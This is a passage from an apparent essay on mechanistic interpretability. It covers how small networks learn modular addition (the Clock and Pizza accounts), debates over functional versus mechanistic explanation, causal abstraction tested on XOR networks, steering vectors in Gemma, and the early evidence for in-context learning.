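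Nanda and colleagues saw the same delay from five random starting points, and with other network designs and other primes. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that some researchers suspected only transformers behaved like this, until others found grokking in different kinds of network. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, or some similar restraint. With enough training data, performance on the training pairs and the unseen pairs improved together, so there was no delay. Still, grokking was repeatable enough to count as a phenomenon before anyone knew what was happening inside the networks.

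A network that has memorised the answers to the roughly 3,800 training pairs and a network that can add behave alike on those pairs. Someone who tested only those pairs would find the same real regularity in both networks, but would be wrong to credit the memorising network with an ability to add. Testing on unseen pairs distinguishes the two networks, but even a perfect score there only rules out simple storage and doesn't show how the network adds.

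### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights and internal values. The method uses trigonometry and is easier to follow with p = 5 than with p = 113.

The network places the numbers on a circle. For some whole number k, called the frequency, it represents each number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p. With p = 5 and k = 1, the five numbers sit 72 degrees apart, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288 degrees.

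The network can then add the numbers by adding their angles. It has only the cosines and sines to work with, but it can combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

```
cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y
```

For 3 and 4 the results are −0.81 and 0.59, the cosine and sine of 504 degrees. This is the same direction as 144 degrees, the position of the number 2. The answer is correct, because dividing 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. The network doesn't need to do the division, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the start.

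Finally, the network compares this direction with the position of every possible answer c. The score for c grows with cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is largest when c is the right answer:

| Answer c | a + b − c | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 |

With p = 5, the right answer scores far higher than any other. With p = 113 and k = 1, the two answers next to it each score 0.9985, compared with 1 for the right answer, so the network would have to multiply all its scores by about 1,500 to make the right answer ten times as probable as either neighbour. That would take large weights, which weight decay discourages. Changing k alone doesn't help, because it only changes which answers score closest to the right one. With k = 14, for instance, they are the answers that are 8 too high or 8 too low.

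But an answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on others, so adding up the scores from several circles increases the right answer's lead. Nanda and colleagues' network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6. That gap makes the right answer more than ten times as probable as any rival, even without multiplying the scores. Another network may use different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains the choice as a sort of lottery, won by a frequency that happens to start out well placed in the random weights.

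### Removing parts, and looking back at training

The formula for the scores, summed over the five frequencies, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's actual scores. A good fit doesn't show that the network depends on those frequencies, so Nanda and colleagues also used ablation. Removing any one of the five from the scores greatly increased the loss, but removing any other frequency did not increase it. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. The rest of the signal was apparently noise, perhaps including remnants of memorised answers.

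They ran a similar test earlier in the network, on what the neurons pass on to the final scores. The method predicts that only ten directions matter there, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping just those ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving every answer the same probability. An ablation often shows only that a part is needed, but these results also suggest that little else is. They are less informative about the middle of the process, where the network has to combine separate facts about a and b into a fact about their sum.

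Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues defined two "progress measures" and used them to look back over training from the start. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the scores, and it falls as the adding mechanism improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only those five are removed, and it rises as the network comes to rely on the mechanism for answers it used to get from memory.

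Judging by these measures, training seems to have had three phases. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples. Between then and about pass 9,400, the adding mechanism was forming. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and test performance suddenly improved as a result of these gradual changes inside the network.

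*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Varma and colleagues (2023) proposed that the memorising and generalising circuits compete, and that weight decay favours whichever gets good results with smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that this account predicted two effects that experiments then confirmed: "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising, and "semi-grokking", in which the late improvement is only partial. Predicting new behaviour is better evidence for a mechanism than fitting a formula to a trained network.

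### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and found evidence that some very similar networks add in another way. They compared two designs at p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to give both numbers the same weight. The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply a function of a by a function of b. Ordinary attention can do this because its weights depend on the input, but fixed attention can only add the two. Both networks still learned to get every sum right.

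The method they attributed to the fixed-attention network, the Pizza, also begins by placing the numbers on a circle. The network then averages the two points. With p = 5, the average of the points for 3 and 4 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 252 degrees. The average for 0 and 2 lies at 72 degrees, as does the average of 1 with itself. All three pairs have the answer 2, and their averages lie on one straight line through the centre because 72 and 252 degrees are opposite directions. Every other answer has its own line, and together the lines cut the disc into slices.

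The network still has to give the same answer for both ends of a line, which it can do by doubling the angle. Doubling 72 degrees gives 144, and doubling 252 gives 504, which is the same direction as 144 degrees, the position of 2. This doesn't require multiplying a's values by b's, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for any angle t, and these neurons can easily compute absolute values. Each neuron outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the outputs of two neurons that receive x and −x add up to |x|.

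The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. Its score for c is roughly

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

so it depends on how far apart a and b are. In the example with p = 5, the right answer scores 1 for the pair 1 and 1, but 0.81 for 3 and 4, and only 0.31 for 0 and 2. With the Clock, it would score 1 every time. On a twelve-hour dial the problem is worse, because the average of 1 and 7 falls exactly at the centre, and so does the average of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. A network that uses the Pizza needs several frequencies partly to cover such cases.

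This makes it possible to tell the two networks apart by removing some of their circles. When Zhong and colleagues left the fixed-attention network with only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right and failed completely at certain distances between a and b. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent. The ordinary network got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the distance. For the fixed-attention network with one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Zhong and colleagues also measured how similarly the scores respond to small changes in a's vector and in b's. The Pizza uses only the average of the two vectors, so the responses should match. The similarity was 99 per cent in the fixed-attention network and 33 per cent in the ordinary network.

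Zhong and colleagues then blended the two kinds of attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched rather sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher share. Some networks in between may have used both methods at once. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in neat circles. Others put them along lines or on curves in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left explaining how these work to later research.

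### Whether there are really two algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. They compare this to searching a graph by visiting all the points one step away, then all the points two steps away, and so on. Programmers can write this search with different data structures, and the resulting machine code may look quite different even though the search is the same.

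The proposed common algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, it must be 4, 9 or 14, so the number is 14. The problem can't be divided exactly like this when p is a prime such as 59, but each frequency can still narrow the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. The right answer is the number that several such groups have in common.

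This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that if neurons respond in simple waves, a number of randomly chosen frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p is enough to separate the right answer well from the others. They then counted the frequencies in trained networks over a wide range of p. Logarithmic curves closely fitted the counts for both of Zhong's designs and for plain networks without attention. A single frequency can work in principle, but it separates the answers so poorly that trained networks rarely use only one.

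*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same team, goes further and argues that the Clock doesn't arise in ordinary training at all. The team downloaded trained networks released by Zhong and colleagues and looked at what enters the neurons at one frequency. In the supposed Clock, the values for all pairs of a and b formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation. The team also trained hundreds of new networks and found that the neurons' preferred inputs were distributed almost identically in the fixed-attention and ordinary designs. In a network that received the vectors for a and b side by side, instead of added together, the values formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The disc is a flattened projection of the torus, so the team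 regards all these networks as using versions of one structure.

The result from Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues counts against a clean division into Clocks and Pizzas, but "almost identically" depends on the measure. They used a statistical distance that is zero when two distributions are the same. For the neurons' preferred inputs, the distance was about 0.03 between the fixed-attention and ordinary networks, and 0.17 to 0.20 between either of these and the side-by-side network. For the similarity measure that Zhong and colleagues had used to rule out the Clock, the distance between the fixed-attention and ordinary networks was 0.78, although the two groups overlapped. The paper's theorem also excludes the Clock only by assuming that each first-layer neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. According to the appendix, some neurons in the ordinary networks also respond to the combined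 sum, with attention acting as a weak kind of multiplication.

The scores in Nanda and colleagues' original network are also hard to reconcile with a pure Pizza. If a network's scores followed the Pizza formula exactly, the best fit of the Clock formula could explain only 8/π², or about 81 per cent, of their variation, because it leaves out the distance between a and b. In the original network, the Clock formula explained 95 per cent. The Clock probably doesn't fully describe these networks, but some of them seem to rely on multiplication more than others.

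Zhong's and McCracken's claims can both be true, at different levels of description, just as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. We need the common algorithm to explain why a much larger p takes only a few more frequencies, and the Pizza mechanism to explain why a network performs poorly when a and b lie on opposite sides of a circle. Williams and colleagues argue that no level of description is uniquely mechanistic, and that lower levels aren't more real than higher ones.

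That still leaves open when two descriptions count as the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations of a model are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. By this principle, the Clock and the Pizza, as Zhong and colleagues define them, would presumably be different, since only the Pizza's scores have to vary with the distance between a and b. Sun and Toneva judge equivalence by how similar the models' internal representations are, so someone still has to decide how much similarity is enough.

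There would be other ways to do modular addition even if every network with neat circles used a single algorithm. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues (2026) that the language model Llama-3.1-8B reuses one base-ten addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours of the day, rather than having a separate circular calculator for each. This gives some reason to trust the model with untested sums, as long as the same mechanism continues to control its answers. The paper also warns that speaking of "the" addition circuit is misleading.

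### Whether a functional explanation is an unfinished mechanistic one

These cases bear on an older dispute about psychology. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, hold that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, meaning mechanistic explanations with some of the structure missing. A functional analysis breaks a capacity into simpler ones, as when we say that a network adds by placing numbers on a circle, combining their positions and comparing the result with each possible answer. On their view, this becomes a complete mechanistic explanation when someone fills in the missing structure. In his summary, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concludes that psychological explanation isn't autonomous from neuroscience, because both describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

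Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, objects that leaving out detail can be a reasonable choice. Scientists want their models to be general and precise, but beyond some point they can't gain more of one without losing some of the other. If mechanists accept generality as an aim, a functional analysis that sacrifices detail for it may be a good explanation. If they don't, functional analysis and mechanistic explanation have different aims, and the first isn't a kind of the second after all.

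The logarithmic rule for frequencies is a good example of what Barberis has in mind. It holds in networks with and without attention, so an explanation that included the workings of attention would be false of some networks and would explain the rest no better. The same general idea extends to another task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes how a transformer learns to multiply modulo a prime using discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 equal 2 to the powers 0, 1, 2 and 3. To multiply 4 by 3, we add the exponents 2 and 3 and keep the remainder after division by 4. The resulting exponent is 1, so the answer is 2.

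Mechanists can reply with a later argument by Craver and David Kaplan that a mechanistic explanation needs only the details that make a difference to the phenomenon. By that standard, the general account of the frequencies omits nothing it needs and can count as mechanistic. But mechanists who accept the standard concede most of what Barberis wanted, since they can no longer call an explanation unsatisfactory simply for leaving out structure.

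Daniel Weiskopf defends autonomy by appealing to multiple realisation. According to *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025), he argues that relations between functions often stay the same when the underlying parts differ, so they are a better basis for generalisation. Jaegwon Kim had argued the opposite, using the example of jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They share some properties, such as their shades of green, but what we learn from samples of one may not hold for the other. The memorising network supports Kim, because it matches the adding network on the training pairs but gives very different outputs on the other pairs. The frequency rule, however, supports Weiskopf. A shared function seems to be a safe basis for generalising in some cases but not in others, and here researchers had to examine the internals of many networks to find out whether it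 was.

Lawrence Shapiro's example, also reported by Rumana, is a 1969 memory experiment in which Saul Sternberg gave people a list of numbers and then asked whether a test number had been on it. They took as long to say yes as to say no. If they had stopped at the first match, they would have been quicker on average to say yes, so Sternberg inferred that they had checked the whole list each time. This explains why the times were equal without mentioning any part of the brain. The Pizza explanation is similar. The network averages two points, and this is enough to explain why it failed at some distances and not at others when it had only one circle left, whichever neurons compute the average.

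Rumana grants that the sketch argument fails for general types of behaviour, but thinks it succeeds when someone wants the full explanation of a single event. This looks right for networks too. If we ask why a particular network gave the answer 2 on one occasion, the explanation should include everything that made a difference, including the attention heads and the neurons. So an account that mentions only circles and angles is incomplete, even if it is true.

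Functional explanations may be worth keeping separate for another reason. Rumana argues that they depend on a task, and that they are a distinct kind of explanation if the task is independent of the mechanism that performs it. Modular addition seems to meet this condition, because arithmetic makes 2 the right answer to 3 + 4 modulo 5, whatever the network's weights are. A complete description of the memorising network's parts would let us predict its answers to unseen pairs, but we would need to refer to the task to call those answers mistakes.

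Success at prediction can support a functional explanation, but predicting answers can't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because both predict a perfect score. A reader who commented on Piccinini's summary defended functional explanations by their predictive success, citing Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on how people solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits. The reader claimed that their account of the task predicted people's behaviour with about 90 per cent accuracy, which would be a striking accident if the account explained nothing.

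Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) applies the mechanists' approach to deep networks. He proposes that researchers divide a network into candidate parts, such as neurons, layers, circuits and patterns of activation, work out which functions each performs, and show how the parts together produce the behaviour. Kästner and Crook similarly recommend using the discovery strategies of the life sciences to work out how a trained system is organised. By this standard, a list of functions is a useful step towards an explanation, and researchers should go on to look for the parts.

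Zhong and colleagues ran through all the possible inputs to check that the Pizza's neurons double the angle, but they treated the neurons as a black box. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the neurons as together approximating an integral, with each one contributing a thin slice of the total. In Piccinini and Craver's terms, this turned a sketch into a fuller mechanism. But the sketch had already explained why numbers on opposite sides of a circle caused trouble, and that explanation did not need to change.

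## A network that computes XOR: testing which explanation fits

The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza is hard to settle partly because even a one-layer adding network has hundreds of neurons. With two neurons, we can run every relevant test by hand. The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, a and b, each of them 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two algorithms for it:

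```
Either-not-both:   (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
Only-one:          (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)
```

Both algorithms give the right output for all four possible inputs. We could identify the memorising network in the last section by testing it on pairs it hadn't seen, but XOR has no other inputs to test, so we cannot tell these algorithms apart by their behaviour.

Now take a network with two hidden neurons, h1 = max(0, a + b) and h2 = max(0, a + b − 1), which outputs 1 when h1 − 2·h2 is more than 0.5:

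| a, b | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

h1 is above zero when at least one input is 1, and h2 is above zero only when both are. This looks like the either-not-both algorithm, with h1 standing for "either" and h2 for "both". We can test this by swapping hidden values between inputs.

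### Swapping hidden values

Suppose we run the network on (1, 0) but replace h2 with the value it has for (1, 1). Then h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, so h1 − 2·h2 is −1 and the output changes from 1 to 0. If we make the same change in the algorithm, "either" stays 1 and "both" becomes 1, so the output is 1 AND NOT 1, which is 0, the same as the network's.

There are 32 such swaps, since we can run any of four inputs, copy from any of four, and replace either neuron. They produce only six combinations of hidden values:

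| h1 | h2 | Network's output | "Either" | "Both" | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All 32 swaps agree with the either-not-both algorithm. The third, fourth and fifth rows are the most informative because those combinations never occur when the network runs normally. For example, an algorithm could also compute XOR by outputting 1 whenever "either" and "both" differ. They differ in the fourth row, but the network outputs 0, so it does not use this algorithm.

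The only-one algorithm fails because (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical hidden values. Suppose some feature of those values stood for "a but not b". If we run the network on (0, 0) and copy the feature from (1, 0), the output should become 1. If we copy it from (0, 1), the output should stay at 0. But we would be copying the same values both times, so the network must give the same output, and one of the predictions must be wrong whichever feature we choose.

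If we treat h1 as "a but not b" and h2 as "b but not a" anyway, 20 of the 32 swaps agree with the only-one algorithm. But eight of the 32 copy from an input to itself, which changes nothing, so they agree automatically. Only 12 of the other 24 agree.

A different network does use the only-one algorithm. Its hidden neurons compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), and it outputs 1 when their sum exceeds 0.5. Either-not-both doesn't fit this network, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same hidden values. So XOR is another case of multiple realisation, but this time we can say which network uses which algorithm.

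### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, generalise this kind of test. They start from an old question in the philosophy of psychology, which is what it takes for a physical system such as a brain to carry out an algorithm. They treat both the system and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for how each variable depends on others. The algorithm is an abstraction of the system if, for every intervention in some agreed set,

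```
translate(result of intervening on the system)
   = result of making the translated intervention on the algorithm
```

In the XOR network, the translation turns h1 into "either" and h2 into "both". But trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables, so researchers often redescribe a layer before looking for the algorithm in it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the function that does this an alignment map. It converts a layer's values into an equally long list of new values, and it must be reversible so that no information is lost. Researchers then assign separate groups of the new values to the algorithm's variables.

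An interchange intervention is activation patching guided by such a map. Researchers copy only the group of values assigned to one variable, then convert the layer back and run the rest of the network. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps in which the outputs match. Researchers usually train the map on one sample of swaps and measure the accuracy on another.

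This makes a claim about how a network carries out a function testable, because the claim predicts what will happen when someone changes the network's internal values. Geiger and others had already used the method in 2024 on a task from animal psychology. The network receives two pairs of objects and must output whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. They couldn't find this algorithm in separate groups of neurons, but found it after rotating the layer, which is a simple kind of alignment map.

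Geiger and colleagues regard computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. On their view, an algorithm explains a network's answers if the algorithm's variables correspond to things in the network that affect those answers. This seems right for the XOR network, where either-not-both correctly predicts what happens if we change h2.

### How many explanations pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests of this sort identify a single explanation. They trained networks small enough to let them list the candidate explanations. One of these networks computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

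They first ran every possible sub-network by itself. Eighty-five of these sub-networks, or circuits, computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate by dividing its values into 0s and 1s. There is often more than one place to divide them. In our network, h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it could be read as OR if we divide below 1, or as AND if we divide above 1. The AND reading fails because neither neuron would then distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 0), which need different outputs. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in all, an average of 535.8 each.

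They then started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values, using interchange interventions as the test. They found 159 placements with perfect accuracy, some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

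The circuit counts probably overstate the problem. Running a sub-network by itself shows what it can do, but it may contribute little when the rest of the network is running. Some of the 159 placements may also be compatible, since an intermediate value can pass through two layers and researchers could find it in both. Two different algorithms also got perfect scores in the same network on a test meant to tell algorithms apart, and that result is harder to dismiss.

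### A spare neuron

We can make this happen in our own network by adding a third neuron, h3 = max(0, a − b), and having the output ignore it. It equals 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 otherwise. Deleting it would never change an output. But the hidden layer now distinguishes (1, 0) from (0, 1), and we can use the following alignment map:

```
"a but not b"  =  h3
"b but not a"  =  h1 − 2·h2 − h3
left over      =  h2
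```

These values are correct for all four inputs. The first two always add up to h1 − 2·h2, which determines the output, so every swap now agrees with the only-one algorithm. Every swap of h1 and h2 still agrees with either-not-both, so both algorithms score 100 per cent.

We can see the problem by running the network on (0, 0) and copying in "a but not b" from (1, 0). Copying h3 alone would not change the output. But the map has to keep its other two values fixed, which requires changing h1 from 0 to 1, and that changes the output. So the map moves information from a neuron the network ignores into one it uses.

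Sutter and colleagues proved that this sort of thing is possible very generally if there are no restrictions on the map. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
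- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, *every* algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map with perfect accuracy. Our original network is an exception only because it loses the difference between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which breaks the second assumption. Large language models probably aren't exceptions in this way, because Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly keep all the information about their inputs, if we ignore rounding.

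They also trained such maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps (which only multiply values by constants and add them up) became much less accurate in the network's third layer. Flexible non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer, and were over 80 per cent accurate even when the network had random weights and couldn't do the task.

The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models, and sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks one accordingly. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted models of all four sizes perfectly before any training. A model with random weights has no method for this task, so the map must have been supplying one.

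### Three ways to reply

An obvious response is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers already use linear ones, on the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions in their internal state. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this hypothesis in the largest Pythia model they tested, which began to learn the names task at around training step 3,000. A complicated map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before then, while a linear map's accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely. They say this inclines them to believe the hypothesis, but that they can't formally justify doing so.

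Using only linear maps could miss real mechanisms, because some small networks are known to store sequences non-linearly. It can also let in false ones. The map for the spare neuron uses only addition and subtraction, so the restriction stops the general theorem from applying but doesn't exclude this example. Ablation does exclude it, because if "a but not b" were really a step in the computation, deleting h3 should make the network fail on (1, 0), and it doesn't.

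Another response is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalisation of this kind. They imagine a child who has learned the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child compares within pairs and then compares the results, the child should also succeed with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others in which finding an algorithm's variables inside a model helped predict how the model would perform on altered versions of a task.

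But Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that even unrestricted maps like Sutter's show that a network implements an algorithm, because anyone with the map can control the network in the algorithm's terms. They deny only that every implementation is a good explanation. This is consistent, but if nearly every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, we learn almost nothing from being told that a network implements a particular one. They also write that Sutter and colleagues found the maps strikingly hard to learn. This fits the failure on new names, and the result for one matching-task algorithm, which stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map, but it is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores elsewhere.

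The remaining option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not mind which of several successful explanations they use. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity will single out one explanation, since it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation for having one extra node.

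Accepting both explanations seems fine as long as they predict the same result for everything we might do to the network. Either-not-both and only-one predict different results if we delete h3, so we have no reason to accept both. Testing more kinds of intervention might resolve some of the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues found in the same way, though nobody has shown that it would resolve all of them.

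### Whether the explanation is already in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think that researchers have something definite to find. They hold that a trained network that generalises contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the "ur-explanation". This is an idealised account in terms of the structures the network has learned. A researcher's explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. Both algorithms are behaviourally faithful to our original XOR network, but only either-not-both is explanatorily faithful.

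Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's case for believing in electrons and other unseen things that science posits. Putnam argued that it would be a miracle if scientific theories predicted so well without being at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it would similarly be a miracle if networks did so well on new data without capturing some structure in the world. They then apply the same argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer very well, and those activations behave as representations should when we intervene on them, we have reason to think it is close to the ur-explanation.

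The results of Méloux and colleagues are a problem for this last step, because many incompatible explanations passed a demanding causal test without any miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that matching every activation is a stricter test that would probably remove many of the rivals. But an explanation that matched them all exactly would just be a copy of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that we can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision, and that the best explanation depends on people's purposes and existing concepts.

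So it seems better to say that a network contains a mechanism rather than an explanation, and that the mechanism makes some explanations true and others false. The XOR network shows whether h2 makes a difference, but not whether we should describe it with two logic gates or with the formula for h2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that humans can understand whatever matters in how such networks behave. They don't argue for this, but they think research on mechanisms can't succeed unless some version of the conjecture is true.

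### Readable information that does not control behaviour

Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. In our network, h2 meets all three as a representation of "both inputs are 1". If we set it to 1 when the input is (1, 0), the network outputs 0, as it would for (1, 1). The spare neuron carries information about which input is on, but it fails the second condition because the network never uses that information.

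Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this difference in a language model. They studied the realization effect, a finding that human gamblers and investors tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, which they might still recover, and less once the loss is settled and the money has gone. Walsh and Barkett gave several language models stories about earlier gains and losses, then asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk between 1 and 5. The models' answers depended on the story but didn't follow the human pattern. Their wagers were higher after large settled losses than after small ones.

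The researchers then looked inside Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. They used 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was settled or still open, and took the difference between the model's average internal states at layer 18 for the two kinds of prompt. The resulting direction also separated settled from open outcomes in new prompts, including some that another model had written, so the internal states did contain this information.

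But using the direction as a steering vector had no clear effect across 648 prompts about risk. The median change in both the wager and the risk level was zero at every strength tested. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs with steering towards "settled", but it also rose by about 12 francs with steering towards "open", which should have had the opposite effect. Without steering, a stronger signal went with larger wagers across all prompts, by 84 francs per standard deviation, but this fell to a statistically insignificant 5 francs with controls for features of the prompts such as topic and amount.

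Several problems weaken the result. About a quarter of the prompts were excluded from each comparison because they lacked a usable pair of answers. Walsh and Barkett also ran a check in which the model only had to label each story as settled or open. Steering towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" labels from 14 to 20 per cent, and steering the other way lowered it to 12 per cent, so the vector seems to have some effect. But the labels were right only about 52 per cent of the time, with or without steering. This check also used a slightly different vector, and some prompts contained the instructions twice.

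If the model could hardly apply the distinction when asked about it directly, there may have been little for the steering to change. The model might also use the information at another layer, or in a form this direction doesn't capture. Interchange interventions might be a fairer test of whether the model acts on the distinction. Copying the value along this direction from a "settled" prompt into its "open" twin would at least keep that value within the range the model normally produces, whereas adding a large vector may not.

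## In-context learning: a behaviour established before its mechanism

Suppose someone gives a language model these three lines to continue:

```
Albert Einstein was German
Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
Marie Curie was
```

In-context learning happens when a model answers better because of examples in its prompt, while its weights stay the same. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the prompt "Albert Einstein was German / Mahatma Gandhi was Indian / Marie Curie was". By itself, the last line could continue with "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw", but after the two examples GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to learn from examples, and it was much too big for anyone to take apart like a small network that computes XOR. Researchers therefore had to decide whether the behaviour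 was real before they could explain it.

Two groups measured in-context learning in 2020. Tom Brown and colleagues, who introduced GPT-3, used few-shot prompting, which means putting several solved examples of a task in the prompt, and counted how often the model got a new case right. GPT-3 beat the previous best results by 18 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and by 3 points on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA. Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how the loss on ordinary text fell as the model had more preceding text to use. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) turned this measurement into a single score, the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. The score was about 0.4 in the models studied,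 so a typical 500th token got about 1.5 times the probability of a typical 50th one.

Researchers had good reasons to accept that the behaviour was real. The effect was large, it appeared in tasks as different as translation and arithmetic, and others could repeat it. It also didn't conflict with anything they knew. The examples are in the prompt, and attention heads move information between positions, so information from the examples had an obvious route to the answer. The case for this behaviour was therefore stronger than the case for the imaginary chatbot that seemed to remember last week's conversation.

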